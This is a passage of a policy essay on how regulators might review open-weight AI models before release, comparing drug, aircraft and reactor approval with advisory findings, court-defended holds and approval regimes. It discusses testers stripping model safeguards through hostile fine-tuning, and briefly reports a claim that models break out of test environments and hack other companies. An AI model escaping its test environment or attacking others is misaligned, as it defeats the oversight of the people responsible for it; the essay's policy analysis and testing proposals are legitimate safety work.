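Rules about how a reviewer behaves would mostly carry over to open-weight models, because a regulator can give reasons and meet a deadline whether it is reviewing a drug or a model, but rules that depend on controlling the product after launch would not. The hardest features to judge are those that make drug approval workable, such as an agreed test and applicants who can afford to pay for it, because they exist only in part for open-weight models.

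Two academic papers considered what approval would involve for AI. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's procedure for new aircraft to any model whose training will use an amount of computing above a high threshold. The developer first needs permission to train. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The regulator later checks the results and, if they are satisfactory, states how the developer may deploy the model and which safety measures must continue.

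Salvador cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing. That count excludes the 346 people who died in 737 MAXs flown by foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the plane.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They argue that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI badly, because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put sound probabilities on many of the harms, and several parties share in building and using a model. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce these difficulties. Publishing the weights makes most of the difficulties worse, because people outside the developer can then change the product.

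### Reasons, deadlines, grounds and experts

A drug company can act on a complete response letter because the letter identifies the defect. A regulator could write a similar letter about a model, but details of how the model helped testers with a pathogen might also help people who want to cause harm. The regulator could give its full reasons to the developer and any judge reviewing the decision, and publish only the test, the pass mark and the result. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a similar arrangement for developers' own safety reports. The developer would file a complete version with the regulator, and someone would rule on disputed redactions.

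Deadlines work when the reviewer has the information it needs at the start, which the NRC lacked when it reviewed Oklo's reactor. For an open-weight model, a complete application would include the weights, the developer's test results, and enough detail about the training for testers to modify the model as an attacker would. The regulator should have a few days to reject an incomplete application before the review period starts. It also needs enough testers, or it will be tempted to order holds just to gain time, as critics say the FDA does.

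Stating the grounds for a decision requires definitions, which take longer to write than politicians expect. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint attaches testing, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to collect evidence on open-weight models, compare it with specified thresholds and act if necessary. This is sound advice if someone sets the thresholds before a developer asks to publish. Salvador's plan would set them during training, which would spare developers the kind of late surprise that ruined Shoreham's owner.

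An applicant can cure an objection if it can change whatever the reviewer objects to. An open-weight developer may be unable to make safeguards permanent, but it can publish a smaller model, retrain without hazardous material, keep the model hosted, or delay release until defenders have prepared. Retraining is expensive and may not work, so changing the release method is often the most dependable cure. A developer whose whole purpose was publishing the weights will reasonably regard that as a refusal.

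Review by outside experts is the easiest feature to carry over. Biologists and security researchers could report on a model while the developer still holds the only copies, as the NRC's advisory committee does on reactors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external use. Independence will be hard to arrange because many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that make them.

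### Staged access before publication

A developer can copy the phases of a drug trial up to the last step. It might let outside testers modify the model on secured machines, then offer the model to the public through its own servers, and finally publish the weights some months later. Z.AI followed a similar order with GLM-5.3.

OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But each stage tested a weaker model than the one released next. Staging also gave OpenAI only some time, because two outside researchers published their own replica of the largest version in August, so OpenAI did not control when the capability became public.

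Vetted access can also fail. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on a public forum. Testers should therefore work on machines that prevent them from copying the weights. This is less convenient for them, but weights sent to hundreds of approved people are likely to become public anyway.

A developer that hosts a model can see how the public uses it with its safeguards in place, but should still run hostile fine-tuning tests, even after months of hosted use without incident.

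Staging also needs an end date. Otherwise a developer could promise to publish, gain goodwill and keep the model hosted indefinitely, or a regulator could keep asking for another month. Hosting is expensive. A university that can afford to post a file may be unable to serve the model to thousands of users, so a government that requires a hosted stage should be ready to lend the computing power.

### An agreed test, a fair comparison and affordable fees

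Because AI has no equivalent of the randomized drug trial, someone must write a complete list of requirements and then design reliable experiments for each. Salvador lists these tasks as two of the five main challenges for AI approval. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking and biological capabilities.

Researchers could assess some dangers with trials like those used for drugs. They could randomly assign volunteers to do a harmless laboratory task with the model's help or with only the internet, then count how many in each group succeed. Unlike a question-and-answer test, this would measure how much the model helps a beginner. But such a trial takes weeks or months to organize and would do little to predict whether a model might escape human control. An agreed standard may therefore be possible for biological risks well before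 it is possible for AI in general.

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because a company applies to sell it for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no stated set of uses. The same model may help a hospital summarize records, a student learn Welsh and a criminal break into a bank, and no regulator can weigh the benefits and risks of all its uses in thirty days.

A regulator can weigh benefits against harms more easily by asking only what publishing the weights would add to hosting the same model. Publishing adds privacy, lower prices, research and the freedom to adapt the model, along with any harm that the developer could have prevented by only hosting it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies that favor open models, argues for the benefits partly from history, noting that open-source software now supports most of the internet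 and that the US military uses it. That is good evidence of how valuable openness can be, but it is less useful for judging the harm, because ordinary open-source software didn't give beginners help with biological weapons.

Review fees work for drugs because a successful applicant gets a product to sell. In fiscal year 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, although it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An open-weight developer gives its model away, and an academic developer may have no revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that audits and compulsory testing could act as a "tollbooth" for startups that try to reach the frontier.

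Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big American labs are warning about AI's dangers just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but the suspicion applies to both sides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

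Having a motive does not show that either side is wrong about the danger. Public funding would weaken the objection about fees more than arguing over motives. The government could pay for the worst-case tests, which may need millions of dollars of computing, and exempt models that a quick screening shows are far below the danger level. Salvador suggests using a computing threshold to decide which models to review but concedes that it may not filter out safe ones.

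### What a developer loses on publication

Rules that require a drugmaker to report side effects and recall bad batches assume that it knows roughly where its product is. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so anyone who downloads them could ignore the continuing safety measures in Salvador's plan.

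The substitutes for a recall protect possible victims rather than control the model. A regulator can retest published models as techniques improve and warn software companies about new methods of attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more carefully. These measures are useful but much weaker than a recall, so more of the protection has to come from the review before publication.

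Open-source developers object that lawmakers often forget this loss of control. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that safety proposals tend to assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In California, developers explained such mistakes to lawmakers and won changes that, in Slater's view, kept the safety goals. The objection is right about any duty to shut down or monitor copies, but it has less force against testing before publication, when one developer usually controls the only copies.

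### Derivative models

The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by risk. A company needs approval before it makes a major change, such as a new formulation. For some moderate changes, it must notify the FDA and wait 30 days. For others, such as a stronger warning on the label, it can act as soon as the agency receives the notice. The company reports minor changes once a year. The system works because the company that holds the approval also controls the changes, and anyone else who wants to sell an altered version needs their own application.

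Thousands of strangers can modify an open-weight model without telling anyone. Legislative proposals differ on which of them should have duties. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used to train the original model to the computing used for fine-tuning.

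Ball's definition is clear, but it could cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on Welsh, so its fairness depends largely on the duties that come with the title. Covering only people who "substantially" change a model would be fairer but less clear. A small change or a low computing bill doesn't prove that a derivative is harmless, because safeguards are cheap to remove.

A better way to decide whether a derivative needs its own review is to compare the effort that went into making it with the effort reviewers put into modifying the original. If reviewers spent $1 million trying to make the original dangerous and it still passed, a derivative that costs $5,000 to make should seldom need another review. A company that adds months of training on biology should need one, because its model may have abilities the first reviewers never saw. The first review would then cover most derivatives in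 advance, much as a drug's approval covers minor changes. This arrangement fails if someone discovers a much cheaper way to modify the model, and the regulator would learn about it only after the weights were public.

Even a good rule will miss people who publish anonymously. It can still bind established companies and the sites that distribute their models, but the original developer's review should account for users who will ignore any rule.

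### Models published abroad

The FDA can stop a foreign drug at the border, and the NRC can refuse to license a foreign reactor on American soil, but people can download a foreign model's weights without any shipment crossing the border. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal safe harbor for American ones. An American review that covered only American developers could therefore delay domestic models while people kept downloading Chinese ones.

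The government could try to ban the Chinese models, an idea the Trump administration was reportedly reviving in July 2026. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a ban and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear without quite saying so that he did not support one. OpenAI competes with the Chinese models, so Brockman's position is some evidence against the theory that American labs want safety rules mainly to get rid of rivals.

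A ban could stop American companies from hosting or selling the models, which would matter to businesses, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading them from a site in China. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but restricting a model after publication misses the main one, publication itself.

Foreign competition weakens the case for an indefinite ban more than the case for a short delay. Open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking by several months, according to AISI's figures, so a 30-day review of an American frontier model would use only part of that lead and give defenders some warning. If a Chinese model of equal ability is already available, holding back the American one protects almost nobody. A regulator should therefore test foreign models as soon as it can get them, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, and use the results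 as the baseline for domestic reviews.

### Compulsory tests with advisory findings

Of the three kinds of review, advisory review depends least on mature testing science. Testers can report an alarming result without first proving that it justifies a ban, and developers have less reason to dispute every detail. The regulator learns from each case and may eventually produce the agreed standards that a stronger system would need. Free speech challenges are also less likely to succeed, because the government can delay a release only briefly and cannot forbid it.

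If developers were liable for harm, a developer that published a model after an official warning would find it harder to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen the damage, and its directors and insurers would know this.

Damages deter a company only up to what it can pay. A startup with $20 million can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $30 million of damage or $30 billion. Victims might also be unable to show which model an attacker used. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more broadly that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. Compulsory testing with liability may well be enough where the possible harm is moderate and the developer can pay for it, but it leaves too much to one company's judgment before an irreversible release that could kill thousands of people.

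### A short hold that the government must defend

A court-defended hold is a fixed wait, modeled on *Freedman*, that only a judge can extend. It protects the public before weights are released, which cannot be undone, and protects developers from indefinite delay by the regulator. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is prudent because a court might strike down a system without them just when the government first needed it.

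A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 has some of these features. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, says it would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In June the company proposed a stronger system, modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the October draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

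Neely expects the effect of such a law to depend on its definitions, including that of "imminent". The word fits open weights poorly because an attacker might need a year to turn a model's help into a weapon. The deaths would not be imminent on the day of publication, but the developer's loss of control over the weights would be. A judge should ask whether the irreversible step is imminent and whether serious harm is likely to follow, however long it takes.

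The main weakness of a hold is that the government has to prove its case with tests that may still be crude. A cautious judge might allow the release of a dangerous model because the evidence was only suggestive. Congress could lower the standard of proof for a first, short extension and raise it for later ones, as evidence accumulates. But the courts might not accept a low standard if they decide that weights are speech.

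### Approval before release

The argument for requiring approval starts from the fact that the developer knows more about the model than the regulator does. The developer has the training records, the engineers and months of experience with the system, while the regulator may have had the file for three weeks. If the model must stay private while its risks are uncertain, the developer has a strong reason to produce good evidence, as Carpenter argues drug companies did once the FDA could refuse them. This argument is stronger when the possible damage is greater.

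Open-weight developers' best-known objection is that such rules would come too early. In a July letter, Nvidia and its allies asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". By September, Slater counted more than 250 organizations besides Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The letter came nearly four months before the SAFE AI outline, so it opposes early restrictions in general rather than anything in that draft. The sponsors disagree, arguing through the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

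Restrictions can be premature if no test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, because requiring approval would then amount to a ban for most developers. But if Congress waits for a perfect test, it may act only after someone has published the model that the law was meant to stop. Congress could require approval only for the few models that exceed a published danger threshold, and let developers offer them through their own servers while they gather evidence. The public could still use these models in the meantime, but without the extra benefits of open weights.

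The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is practical for a handful of large labs but less so for a university group spread across four countries. The draft would also let states set stricter rules. A developer that hosts its model can block users in one state, but published weights are available in all fifty, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the others. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they have time to address both problems.

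### A warning on day 20

In an invented example, an American company submits a complete application to publish an open-weight model, and a 30-day review begins. On day 20, testers who have removed the model's safeguards ask it to find mistakes in instructions for growing a dangerous virus. It solves 14 of 20 problems. On a different set of 20, the best open-weight model already available solves 8, and the best hosted model solves 15 with its safeguards off.

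The result is worrying but uncertain. If the two open-weight models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 11 percent of the time. The testers have ten days to repeat the test with 100 problems for each model. If the scores are 70 and 40, chance will no longer be a plausible explanation.

Under advisory review, the regulator tells the company the first result immediately and the second when it is ready. The company may publish after day 30, whatever the second test finds. A careful company would keep the model hosted while it looked for a fix, but one that was running out of money or expected a rival to publish first might publish anyway. If the regulator announced its finding just before the release, it would also tell attackers which file to download, so it might do better to warn vaccine researchers and DNA suppliers privately first.

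Those ten days matter much more if the regulator has to defend a hold in court. If the gap disappears in the second test, the company publishes on day 31 and has lost only the ordinary waiting time. If the gap persists, the regulator goes to court by day 30 with a public summary and sealed evidence. If the judge then has 60 days to rule, as in the 1971 customs case, the hold on the weights ends by day 90 unless the government wins.

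In court, the company would argue that its model is no better than the hosted one, which solved 15 problems. The government would reply that the hosted model's safeguards normally prevent this kind of help and that its developer can ban a suspicious user. That reply would be weak if anyone could get around the safeguards in an hour, so the judge would need evidence about both models. If testers had found the problem on day 29, the government would have had almost no time to prepare, so the law should allow one short extension when the regulator has put a serious finding in writing.

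If the law requires approval, the company cannot publish on day 31 unless the regulator has signed the approval, even if the model passes the second test. If the second test confirms the danger, the company must show that it has fixed the problem or that the finding is wrong. It might retrain the model without the relevant biology and apply again, but there is no day-90 deadline for a decision.

| Design | Day 31, if the second test clears the model | Day 31, if it confirms the danger | Who must decide, and by when |
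|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory finding | Company may publish | Company may publish | Company, whenever it likes after day 30 |
| Court-defended hold | Company may publish | Weights stay private while the judge considers | Regulator by day 30, judge by day 90 |
| Approval before release | Weights stay private until approval | Weights stay private | Regulator, with no final deadline |

Suppose that on day 60 a Chinese company publishes a model that solves 70 of the same 100 problems. If the American company took the regulator's advice and waited, it can reconsider at once. Under the hold, it can ask the judge to end the case, and the government would struggle to explain what further delay would achieve. Under the approval system, the company still cannot lawfully publish its model until the regulator acts, although almost anyone can now get the same help elsewhere. An approval law for open weights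 would need a quick way to reopen a refusal when a comparable model is published elsewhere.
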